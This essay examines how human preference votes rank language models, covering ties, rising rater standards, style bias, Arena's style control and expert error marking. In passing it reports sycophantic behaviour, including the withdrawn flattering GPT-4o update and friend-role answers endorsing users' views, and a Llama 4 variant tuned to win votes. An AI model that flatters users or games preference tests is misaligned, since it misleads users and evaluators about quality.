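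Bradley–Terry ratings have the same limitation. They use a slightly different curve, but a rating gap is still a difference in quality measured in units of noise. If the noise doubled for every rater and every answer, most rating gaps would shrink by about half, even though no model had changed.

Knowing who cast each vote does not settle whether the models are alike or the raters can't see the difference. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each rater a sensitivity score, which multiplies the rating gap between the two models. Doubling every model's rating and halving every rater's sensitivity would leave all the predicted votes the same, so the paper fixes the scale by making the sensitivities add up to one. The method can show which raters are more sensitive than others in the group, but not whether the whole group has become less sensitive over time.

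Noise can also differ from one answer to another. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (also 1927), Thurstone imagined two handwriting specimens of equal quality, one easy to judge and the other ambiguous. Perhaps 90% or 95% of judges would prefer the easy one to a much poorer specimen, but only 70% or 80% would prefer the ambiguous one. Similarly, a model that writes long technical answers might beat weak models less often than an equally good model that writes plainly.

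Evaluators usually can't count how many votes were right because, as Thurstone noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, such judgments have no objective standard of correctness. Evaluators can measure only how often people make the same choice.

### Three explanations for a near-even vote

An evaluator can still look for the cause of a near-even vote by changing one part of the test at a time.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
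|---|---|
| The models are equally good | The vote stays near even on harder prompts and with expert raters |
| The prompts are too easy to show a difference | The same raters clearly prefer one model on harder prompts |
| Raters cannot perceive the difference | Experts, or raters with more time, clearly prefer one model on the same answers |

If two models are asked for the capital of France and both answer Paris, there may be no difference to see. Easy prompts like this shrink the numerator of Thurstone's fraction, while poor perception enlarges the denominator. Equality is the hardest explanation to establish, because a harder prompt or a better-informed rater might reveal a difference that earlier tests missed. For example, an evaluator who compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat only on film recommendations could have mistaken them for near equals, although GPT-4 was far ahead on game programming.

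Often a test lacks the comparison needed to tell whether the models are alike or the raters can't see the difference. In *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026), a test of writing in Cambodia's main language, one native speaker ranked the answers that four frontier models and two small ones gave to 40 questions. An automatic score agreed with the speaker's order for 97.4% of pairs with one frontier answer and one small-model answer, but for only 59.8% of pairs with two frontier answers, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The frontier answers may have been about equally good, or the speaker's ranking or the automatic score may have been too noisy to separate them. Having more speakers rank the same answers would help show which.

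A near-even vote can also hide strong but opposite preferences. Thurstone warned that his method might not suit a group "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model for such groups, which divides each judge's scores into a consensus ranking, the judge's sensitivity to that consensus, and the judge's own leanings.

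They give the example of a correct but terse piece of code and a polished one with a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers the correct code 62% of the time, while each of two general raters prefers the polished code 85% of the time. If all three vote equally often, the correct code wins only 31% of the votes, and collecting more votes makes that result more certain. If the expert cast 74% of the votes instead, the result would be almost exactly even, although no rater was indifferent. To detect this kind of split, an evaluator has to know which rater, or at least which group of raters, cast each vote.

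### Do ties mean that two models are equal?

Ties could be a sign that models have become alike, and rankings usually treat them that way. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), for example, describes a tie as a judgment that two models performed equally and adds a formula for how often ties should occur.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questioned this interpretation. The researchers studied three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 search systems and 30,000 of 17 models that answer questions about images. Draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of each set. These draws probably include "both are bad" votes, since ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes together made up 35.7% of Arena's public log up to August 2024.

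The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the prompts in 3,000 of the text comparisons from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, where both models can arrive at the same answer. If 35% of votes are normally draws, about 48% would be draws on the easiest prompts and 47% on the most objective.

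This supports the idea that some prompts are too easy to separate two models. But easy prompts cannot explain most draws, because draws were about equally common at every difficulty level above the lowest. Combining ties with "both are bad" votes may have hidden part of the effect, because an easy prompt should produce more ties but fewer cases in which both answers are bad.

Tang and colleagues also found that draws were nearly as common between models with very different ratings as between closely rated ones. Draws were less likely only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest rating gaps, with ratios of 0.89 to 0.96. They concluded that draws mostly do not mean that two models are equally able.

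The evidence does not show that draws are unrelated to how close two models are, because noisy perception would produce much the same pattern. Suppose raters call a draw whenever two answers seem closer than some fixed amount, and that this happens 35% of the time when the models are equally good. By Thurstone's formula, draws would still make up 33% of votes between models 100 rating points apart, and 28% at 200 points. A single draw is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal.

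In a third test, the researchers checked whether draws help to predict later votes. They went through the votes in order, predicting each one from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates for draws, their predictions improved slightly, even though they still had to predict draws. With Bradley–Terry ratings, accuracy on the search comparisons rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no gain. Across four rating methods, the average improvement was between 0.5% and 3% of the original accuracy. Draws therefore seem to add little to a ranking, but the gain from ignoring them is also small.

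### When the same raters can answer one question but not another

People may be unable to compare two models on one quality yet clearly prefer one of them overall. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested this with HUMAINE, a pairwise comparison run by the marketplace Prolific. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain at £9 an hour, in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census figures.

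Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two of 28 unnamed models. The conversation had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. The participant then picked a winner, or called a tie, on five questions. The whole task took about 15 minutes. Petrova and colleagues gave these tie rates for four of the questions:

| Question | Ties |
|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
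| Task performance and reasoning | 32% to 39%, depending on age |
| Communication style | 17% to 20%, depending on age |
| Overall winner | 10% |

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65%. The models may have become equally safe, or safety may be hard to judge in this kind of test. They favour the second, which is plausible because people chose their own topics and 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. Someone who asks for a recipe or a football result doesn't see how the model would respond to a dangerous request. But the study cannot rule out that the models were equally safe, because it did not also test them in conversations designed to raise safety problems.

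Participants declared a tie for overall winner in only 10% of comparisons, even though the software favoured pairs whose outcome was hard to predict. They were therefore willing to choose, but the low tie rate does not show that they could tell the models apart. People who see no real difference may still pick a side, and their votes will then split evenly.

A question with a high tie rate can still be useful. For every 100 comparisons, raters cast 35 decisive votes on the safety question and 90 on the overall question, so the safety question needs 2.6 times as many comparisons to get the same number of decisive votes. With equal numbers of comparisons, it would still separate two models as well as the overall question if its preference margin were 1.6 times as large, for example if one model won 59.6% of decisive votes on safety and 56% overall.

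HUMAINE also found that groups of raters disagreed, especially by age, which can make a pooled vote misleading. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Chance also moves ranks, but it is unlikely to explain why age moved them about twice as much, because the groups had similar numbers of comparisons. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older people in both countries.

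Participants aged 55 and over also called more ties on the overall question than those aged 18 to 34 (12.5% compared with 9.7%). Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell the models apart. But older people may instead be more willing to call a tie, and the tie rates alone do not show which explanation is right.

### What happened when the models stayed the same

Most trends in human votes were measured while the models themselves were changing. When Meta's raters found it harder to choose between versions of Llama 2, for example, both the answers and the prompts had changed. Repeating a comparison of two fixed models removes much of the uncertainty about the cause, because any change in the win rate has to come from the raters, the prompts, or the way the website runs and displays the models.

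Chen and colleagues found many such comparisons in Arena's votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept 106 models released as fixed versions, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, and left out names that a developer could redirect to a newer model. These models formed 2,231 pairs with 1,260,967 votes. The researchers estimated how the votes changed from month to month within each pair. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

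| | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| Ties | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Decisive votes | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Visitors increasingly rejected both answers, although the models were the same. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while ties hardly changed. In all 14 model pairs that visitors judged at least 50 times both early and late in the period, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, on average from 15.5% to 23.3%.

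If visitors had become worse at telling the answers apart, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have moved towards 50%. In 2024 it did not. The 95% interval for the total change between January and August runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.9. By Thurstone's formula, a fall of 1.9 points from the 2024 average of 66.5% would mean about 14% more noise. A much larger decline in visitors' ability to tell the answers apart is therefore unlikely, provided that the prompts stayed about equally good at revealing differences between the models.

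The evidence for 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share dropped in the first months, at its lowest to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed four to six points below. A lasting drop of five points would correspond to about a third more noise. But the May 2023 level is uncertain, because visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024 and the early votes covered only a small set of models. The linear trend over the whole period was slightly upward and not statistically significant.

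### Could something other than the raters have changed?

Harder prompts would produce more bad answers even if people's standards stayed the same. Arena's public log omits the prompts' text but records their language, whether they involve code or mathematics, and seven labels for qualities such as complexity. When Chen and colleagues controlled for all of these, "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.63 points a month. The monthly rise was 1.30 points on easy English prompts with a single exchange, and there was a rise in each of the seven most common languages.

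Prompt features missing from the log could still have contributed to the rise. By one standard calculation, they would have to be 36 times as important as the recorded features to explain all of it. Under a much more generous assumption about how well prompts can predict votes, they would have to be 2.7 times as important. Prompts therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could explain part of it.

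A company can also run a fixed model differently, for example by giving it new hidden instructions or a shorter length limit. Such changes often alter answer length, so the researchers separately examined pairs of models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The rise was 1.16 points a month. It was 1.41 for dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 2.12 for open-weight models.

Arena's developers changed the code of the voting page 56 times during the period, including 11 major changes. If a new layout had made people press "both are bad" more often, the share of those votes should have jumped when the layout changed. The share moved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at major changes, the same as on dates the researchers chose for comparison, and the only two significant moves were downward. Between changes, the share kept rising, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending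 on how finely the researchers divided the period.

The last possibility is that demanding people replaced easy-going ones. The log gives each vote a scrambled code based on the voter's network address, so the researchers could follow 24,508 addresses that voted over at least a month. The rise within the same address was 1.90 points a month. It was 2.30 points when they compared votes from the same address on the same pair of models at least a month apart, though from only 11,642 votes. Several people may share an address, but this is still good evidence that individual voters became harsher.

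New voters became harsher over time too. The chance that a voter's first recorded vote on a given pair was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later that they arrived. Later arrivals may have become used to better chatbots elsewhere. A change in who votes could also contribute, but it would not explain why returning voters became harsher.

The change affected nearly all models alike. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, subtracting the monthly changes in pairs that did not include it reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Visitors did not vote more harshly just after seeing a strong model, so the shift seems to come from gradual experience rather than immediate contrast.

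Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as chatbots improved. An average model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, but visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period as at the start. The votes do not show whether people expected more or noticed more faults because they looked more closely.

### What this means for close rankings

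Visitors to Arena did not get measurably worse at picking the stronger of two fixed models in 2024. But the comparisons that drew decisive votes in August were not a random sample of the kind that drew them in January. If people would mostly have picked the weaker model in the comparisons that shifted to "both are bad", losing those votes could have hidden some decline. The overall figure could also hide opposite changes in different pairs of models.

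Rising standards can still make a ranking less efficient. A fall of 1.96 percentage points a month in the share of decisive votes adds up to about 14 points over the part of 2024 that the log covers. If that share falls from 70% to 56% for a pair of models, the site needs 25% more votes to collect the same number of decisive ones.

They can also shrink rating gaps even when voters tell the models apart as well as before, if the ranking counts "both are bad" votes as half-wins, like ties. If X wins 66.5% of decisive votes, the same fall in decisive votes cuts its lead from 82 rating points to 65. The gap shrinks because voters reject both answers more often, but someone looking only at the ratings might think the models had become closer in quality.

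These votes do not show whether better answers have continued to offset higher standards since August 2024. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which appeared most often in the log, now ranks far below the best models.

The results also come mainly from pairs that were easier to separate than today's leaders. The stronger model won about two thirds of decisive votes in 2024, whereas Google's best model wins about 55% against the fourth-placed developer's best in November 2026. The newer models may be closer in quality, with visitors perceiving that quality as clearly as before. But if the remaining differences lie in long arguments or specialist facts, the answers may be hard to judge, like Thurstone's ambiguous specimens, which would add noise to every vote. The 2024 result can't settle which explanation is right, because noise depends on the answers as well as on the people who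 judge them.

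## What do raters go by when they cannot check an answer?

Raters who cannot check an answer judge it by visible features such as its length, layout, and confident or friendly tone. Checking may take longer than a rater is willing to spend, as with a list of twelve historical dates, or require knowledge the rater lacks, as with a drug dose. The ranking counts these votes the same as votes on answers that raters did check, so a test can quickly and reliably separate two models on a quality that nobody meant to measure.

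Suppose model X answers 90% of prompts correctly and model Y 70%, and the two make their mistakes independently. If raters check the answers and find that only one is correct, they choose it. Otherwise, they go by style and choose Y 60% of the time.

| Share of comparisons that raters check | X's win rate | Decisive votes needed to detect a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.3% | 350 |
| 75% | 50.05% | More than 10 million |
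| 100% | 53.4% | 2,300 |

If raters check one comparison in ten, 350 votes are enough to rank model Y above model X, even though Y makes three times as many mistakes. If they check three quarters of comparisons, the models look equal because X's accuracy and Y's style cancel out. A near-even vote can therefore hide real differences in both accuracy and style.

### How confident wording hides mistakes

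Paid raters look for shortcuts, and it is easier to tell whether a text reads well than whether it is true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much this matters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They hired workers through Prolific to judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Another group marked whether it contained each of ten kinds of error. The texts appeared in pairs, but workers scored each one separately, so the results are ratings rather than votes.

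Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's overall score the most. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented the request, lowered it much less. The workers looking for errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair of texts for ten kinds of error.

First impressions also affected the error marks. The researchers sometimes included a text written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Asking raters to score accuracy separately is therefore only a partial remedy, though workers who had just looked for errors did give overall scores that followed the errors more closely.

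In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. They then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many actually contained errors. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
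| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Technical vocabulary did not mislead them in this way. Workers reported errors slightly less often in answers in complex language (4.4%) than in answers in simple language (5.1%), and the researchers also found fewer errors in the complex answers.

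The researchers' percentages come from only about 60 answers for each instruction, so chance may explain why they found more errors in the authoritative answers than in the ordinary ones. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between workers and researchers on the authoritative answers, 2.2% compared with 24.6%, is far too large to be due to chance.

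Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the scores, or good answers may have sounded more assertive. Either way, training a model on human approval can raise approval without making its answers more correct.

### When lay people and experts judge the same answers

If lack of knowledge is part of the problem, experts should notice things that lay raters miss. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested this on emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 write three answers to each of about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It wrote one with no special instruction, one as a close friend, and one as a licensed therapist.

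As rated by two model judges, both roles made the answers more comforting. But answers in the friend role agreed with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than those in the therapist role, and were less likely to suggest another way of seeing them. For example, if someone writes that a colleague is plotting against them, an answer in the friend role is more likely to say that it certainly looks that way.

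The researchers then asked 94 American adults to read one post each, with all three answers, and mark which of these behaviours they saw. Two raters from a university counselling programme did the same for 60 of the answers. Both trained raters found that 30 answers endorsed the writer's view in some way, and a majority of the lay raters noticed this in 18 of them. The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

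The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 cases even though the researchers had told them what to look for, which is help an ordinary voter doesn't get. The sample is small, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also often disagreed with each other about endorsement, with an agreement score of 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Endorsement isn't always a fault either, since someone who has been treated badly may need to hear it. The similar helpfulness ratings therefore don't prove that the lay raters were wrong, but a developer who looked only at such ratings would not have noticed the change in behaviour.

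Two other comparisons found large gaps between crowd workers and experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median agreement of 0.33 between the two groups, with crowd workers giving higher marks. It suggests that the crowd workers gave speakers credit for meaning well.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd and expert ratings of summaries on four qualities, including consistency with the source article. The crowd's ratings did not follow the experts' on any of them. On consistency, which raters can judge only if they also read the article, agreement was −0.35, worse than chance. Part of that gap may come from how people used the scale, since the summaries seldom contradicted their sources but the crowd spread its ratings more evenly between high and low.

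People may also rely on familiar signs of authority. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India in which people chose between two medical chatbots, Max, which prescribed medication, and Verity, which declined to. Among participants with more education, 64% preferred Verity, compared with 28% of those with less. Several participants said a consultation without a prescription had little value, because they expected the chatbot to behave like their doctor.

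### Experts also vote on presentation

Expert raters know more about the subject, but they can also be hurried, and they care about presentation too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers from 13 models, made by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness, so the researchers could compare each vote with the same clinician's scores.

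In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians chose the answer they rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and the one they rated more harmful only 4.0% of the time. But in 39% of comparisons they rated the chosen answer no higher than the other on accuracy, and in 46% no higher on harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 versus 0.551 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1).

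Elhassan and colleagues' figures are more reassuring than their conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Most of the 46% were ties, in which the clinician thought both answers equally harmless, so choosing the clearer one was sensible. The researchers also count completeness as a surface feature, although a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is worse. But the clinicians may have scored an answer higher because they already liked it, as Hosking and colleagues' workers seem to have done. That would make the votes and the scores agree more than they should.

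The ranking from these votes would still be a poor guide to safety. The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered different sets of cases, which may explain some of the difference. But a hospital choosing between them would need to know the failure rates, which it could not learn from the preference scores alone.

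### GPT-4o mini and Arena's style control

In August 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Arena with Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ranked above GPT-4 Turbo, which had been one of OpenAI's best models only months earlier. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) opens by asking why GPT-4o mini did so well and Claude so badly, contrary to people's own experience with the models. It answers that voters were partly rewarding style, and introduces a correction called style control.

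The correction starts by counting four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For each vote and each feature, it takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

The division makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The researchers then rescale the four measures so that they are comparable, and add them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

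P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here s is again a model's strength, each z is one of the rescaled style differences, and each γ is a coefficient measuring how much that difference influences voters. A computer fits the strengths and coefficients to the votes together. The ranking uses only the strengths, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

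Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual for this kind of rescaling, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's wins 56.2% of the time. That advantage equals 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on the text ranking of November 2026. The same difference in lists equals only about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

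The table shows how the correction changed the ranks of some well-known models. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Controlling length | Controlling formatting | Controlling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
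| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When the rankings were adjusted for style, four models that had shared sixth place spread out between fourth and eighteenth. On hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first. But the overall leader stayed the same, so voters were not rewarding style alone.

Arena has since used the same method for other influences on votes. In 2026 it ran chats that turned into comparisons partway through, and voters tended to favour a model from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula to estimate and remove this advantage. But it went back to the ordinary formula for its ranking of search systems in August 2025, because style affected votes differently in search than in chat.

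### What style control cannot separate

The correction does not separate misleading style from style that makes an answer better. LMSYS acknowledged this limit with the example of reasoning questions, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The formula gives each model its own strength, so the length coefficient comes mainly from cases in which a model's answer was longer than usual compared with its opponent's. If a model writes more when it has more useful content to include, those answers may win on their content, but the formula attributes the wins to length. Every model that usually gives thorough answers then loses some rating points it should have kept.

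Using one coefficient for all prompts has a similar drawback. A numbered list helps someone follow a recipe but would be out of place in a letter of condolence. The formula gives both lists the same credit, which is too little for the recipe and too much for the letter.

Style control also cannot add the information about accuracy that votes lack when raters don't check the answers. In the example at the start, where raters check one comparison in ten, even a perfect correction for Y's style would raise X's win rate only to 51.4%. That puts the models in the right order, but detecting such a small lead takes about 14,000 votes. If raters checked every answer and had no preference for either style, X would win 60% of comparisons, and about 260 votes would be enough.

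The correction also adjusts only for features that someone has measured. The first version ignored tone, for example, so a model could still gain by sounding enthusiastic. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis to the correction and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. These are raw win rates, so part of the advantage may come from better models also writing more cheerfully. Correcting for tone, emojis and formatting together lowered xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, and raised Claude 3.7.

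### Llama 4 and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that it was not the model Meta had released to the public. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

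Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could rank near the top. He said the released model had no such tuning and ranked lower. This problem is separate from Meta's private testing of many variants. A developer that knows what voters like could reach a high rank with a single variant. The score would accurately measure how much voters liked that variant, but people could learn little from it about the model available to them.

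The same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, about a week after releasing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to shape its models, and it attributed the fault to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

Like a pairwise comparison, a thumbs-up on a single answer records how someone reacts soon after reading. Someone may be pleased when a chatbot praises their business plan, then discover the plan's flaw months later, when it is too late to change the vote. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later statement that Willison quotes, it added that personality problems should be enough to stop a launch, and that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.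 Chi and colleagues found that agreement can be hard to recognise as a fault in answers to such questions.

### Should style count?

Many people would argue that tone and clarity belong in a preference test because they matter to users. Arena lists helpfulness, tone, formatting and emotional resonance as components of human preference. A correct explanation doesn't help a reader if it is too dense to follow. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study with ten lay people and five physicians, found that the ChatGPT answers physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand. A ranking by accuracy alone would have rewarded those answers. With Gemini, accuracy and lay trust rose together, so the two do not always conflict.

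The objection is convincing when raters can tell for themselves whether an answer worked. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and suggests this is because some visitors ask the chatbot to make fun of them. If so, tone is most of what those visitors asked for, and removing its effect would make the test worse.

A rater's preference is a less convincing measure of quality when the answer makes claims that the rater has not checked. One test is whether the rater would still choose the same answer after learning about its mistakes. Someone who laughed at a joke probably would, but someone who preferred a confident answer about a drug dose would presumably change their mind on learning that the dose was wrong, so their original vote did not reflect what they wanted.

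Publishing the ordinary ranking and the style-controlled one side by side is a reasonable compromise, because a large difference between a model's two ranks shows that presentation matters to its popularity. A reader who wants a pleasant writing assistant can use the ordinary ranking. But neither ranking measures how often a model is wrong, and a reader who needs to know that needs a test in which somebody checked the answers.

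## How can a human test be made to separate strong models again?

Without collecting more votes, an evaluator can make a human test more sensitive by choosing tasks on which the models differ more, helping raters judge more consistently, or measuring something other than preference. Machine translation researchers tried all three before the same problem arose with chatbots.

### What translation researchers changed

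By 2018 a leading translation program seemed to match professional translators on Chinese news, at least when raters judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had raters compare human and machine translations both as isolated sentences and as whole documents. The raters clearly preferred the human translations for accuracy only when they judged whole documents.

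Some mistakes are visible only across sentences. If a program translates a company's name in two ways, each sentence reads well, but someone reading the whole article may think it is about two companies. Showing raters the whole document therefore let them see a larger difference without having to be more careful.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, changed the raters and the task as well. They studied top systems from the yearly competition at WMT, a machine translation conference, where crowd workers had scored the translations. Professional translators instead read the translations in context and marked each error. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking and placed human translations clearly above machine translations. Because the raters, the task and the context all differed, the result does not show which change mattered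 most.

WMT now relies on raters marking errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two such methods as WMT's de facto gold standards. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, raters mark each faulty stretch of text and record the error's type and severity, and a formula turns these marks into a score. In Error Span Annotation, raters skip the types and give an overall score from 0 to 100, using their marks as a guide. WMT's 2026 evaluation used Error Span Annotation for 48 systems. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that raters completed 102,060 items and marked 561,481 errors, or about five and a half per item, whereas a pairwise vote on the same text would have recorded a single choice.

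The results still depend on who does the marking. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's raters with highly skilled translators who used a related method with five levels of severity. The translators' marks covered 90% of the errors that WMT's raters found, while the WMT marks covered 21% of the translators'. A separate round of marking with Error Span Annotation covered 52%, so the gap is probably not due to the method alone. But marking more text increases the overlap with anyone else's marks, and some of the extra marks may not be real errors.

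Harder texts matter too. WMT's organisers gave the report on their 2025 competition the subtitle *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*.

### Recognising a machine is a different task

People are often bad at telling whether a machine produced a piece of work. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that untrained readers did no better than chance at telling text by OpenAI's GPT-3 from human writing. Brief training raised accuracy to 55% at most. People do somewhat better with images. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgments from an online game and found that players were right 62% of the time.

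These results are only weak evidence about whether people can choose the better of two answers, because raters can prefer one answer without recognising which model wrote either. A reader may recognise a chatbot's tidy style at once and have no preference, or may strongly prefer one text but guess wrongly who wrote it.

### What a costlier vote has to achieve

Most ways of improving a human test make each vote more expensive. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the preference margin, so a method that multiplies the price of a vote by k saves money only if it multiplies the margin by more than √k. The table applies this rule to two models, one of which wins 52% of comparisons judged by crowd workers.

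| Price compared with a crowd worker's vote | Margin must grow by a factor of | Win rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 52.8% |
| 5 times | 2.2 | 54.5% |
| 20 times | 4.5 | 58.9% |
| 60 times | 7.7 | 65.5% |

The lawyers' quick comparisons in the earlier budget match the row for 5 times, and the professionals' hour-long comparisons match the row for 60 times. The rule applies only if both tests measure the same thing.

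### Harder prompts

Harder prompts enlarge the true difference between models. Suppose half of all prompts show no difference, so votes on them are random. If the evaluator can remove those prompts, the margin on the rest is twice as large as the original margin, and the test needs only a quarter as many votes.

In December 2025, Arena recommended its expert-level prompts for telling frontier models apart. MT-Bench's curated questions were an earlier attempt to do this. A more recent example, Google DeepMind's benchmark *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), has 200 professional tasks that depend on visual material such as floor plans, circuit diagrams and X-rays. A model has to combine several files and usually produce a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. Experts wrote 14,284 pass-or-fail criteria, an average of 71 per task.

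The researchers divided the criteria into those that four earlier models all routinely met and the rest. They then tested four newer models and had another model grade the work. The table shows the share of criteria each newer model met, weighted by importance.

| Model | Easy criteria | Harder criteria | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.4% | 54.3% | 71.9% |
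| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8% | 53.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.2% | 50.2% | 69.3% |

The gap between first and fourth place is 6.3 points on the harder criteria and 3.9 on all criteria. But the margins of error are also about one and a half times as wide on the harder criteria, so using only those criteria separates the models only slightly better. All four models met nearly all the easy criteria, so those criteria raised every score by a similar amount and added little noise.

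Removing easy prompts helps more in a pairwise test, because raters vote at random on them. It can also free raters' time for harder prompts.

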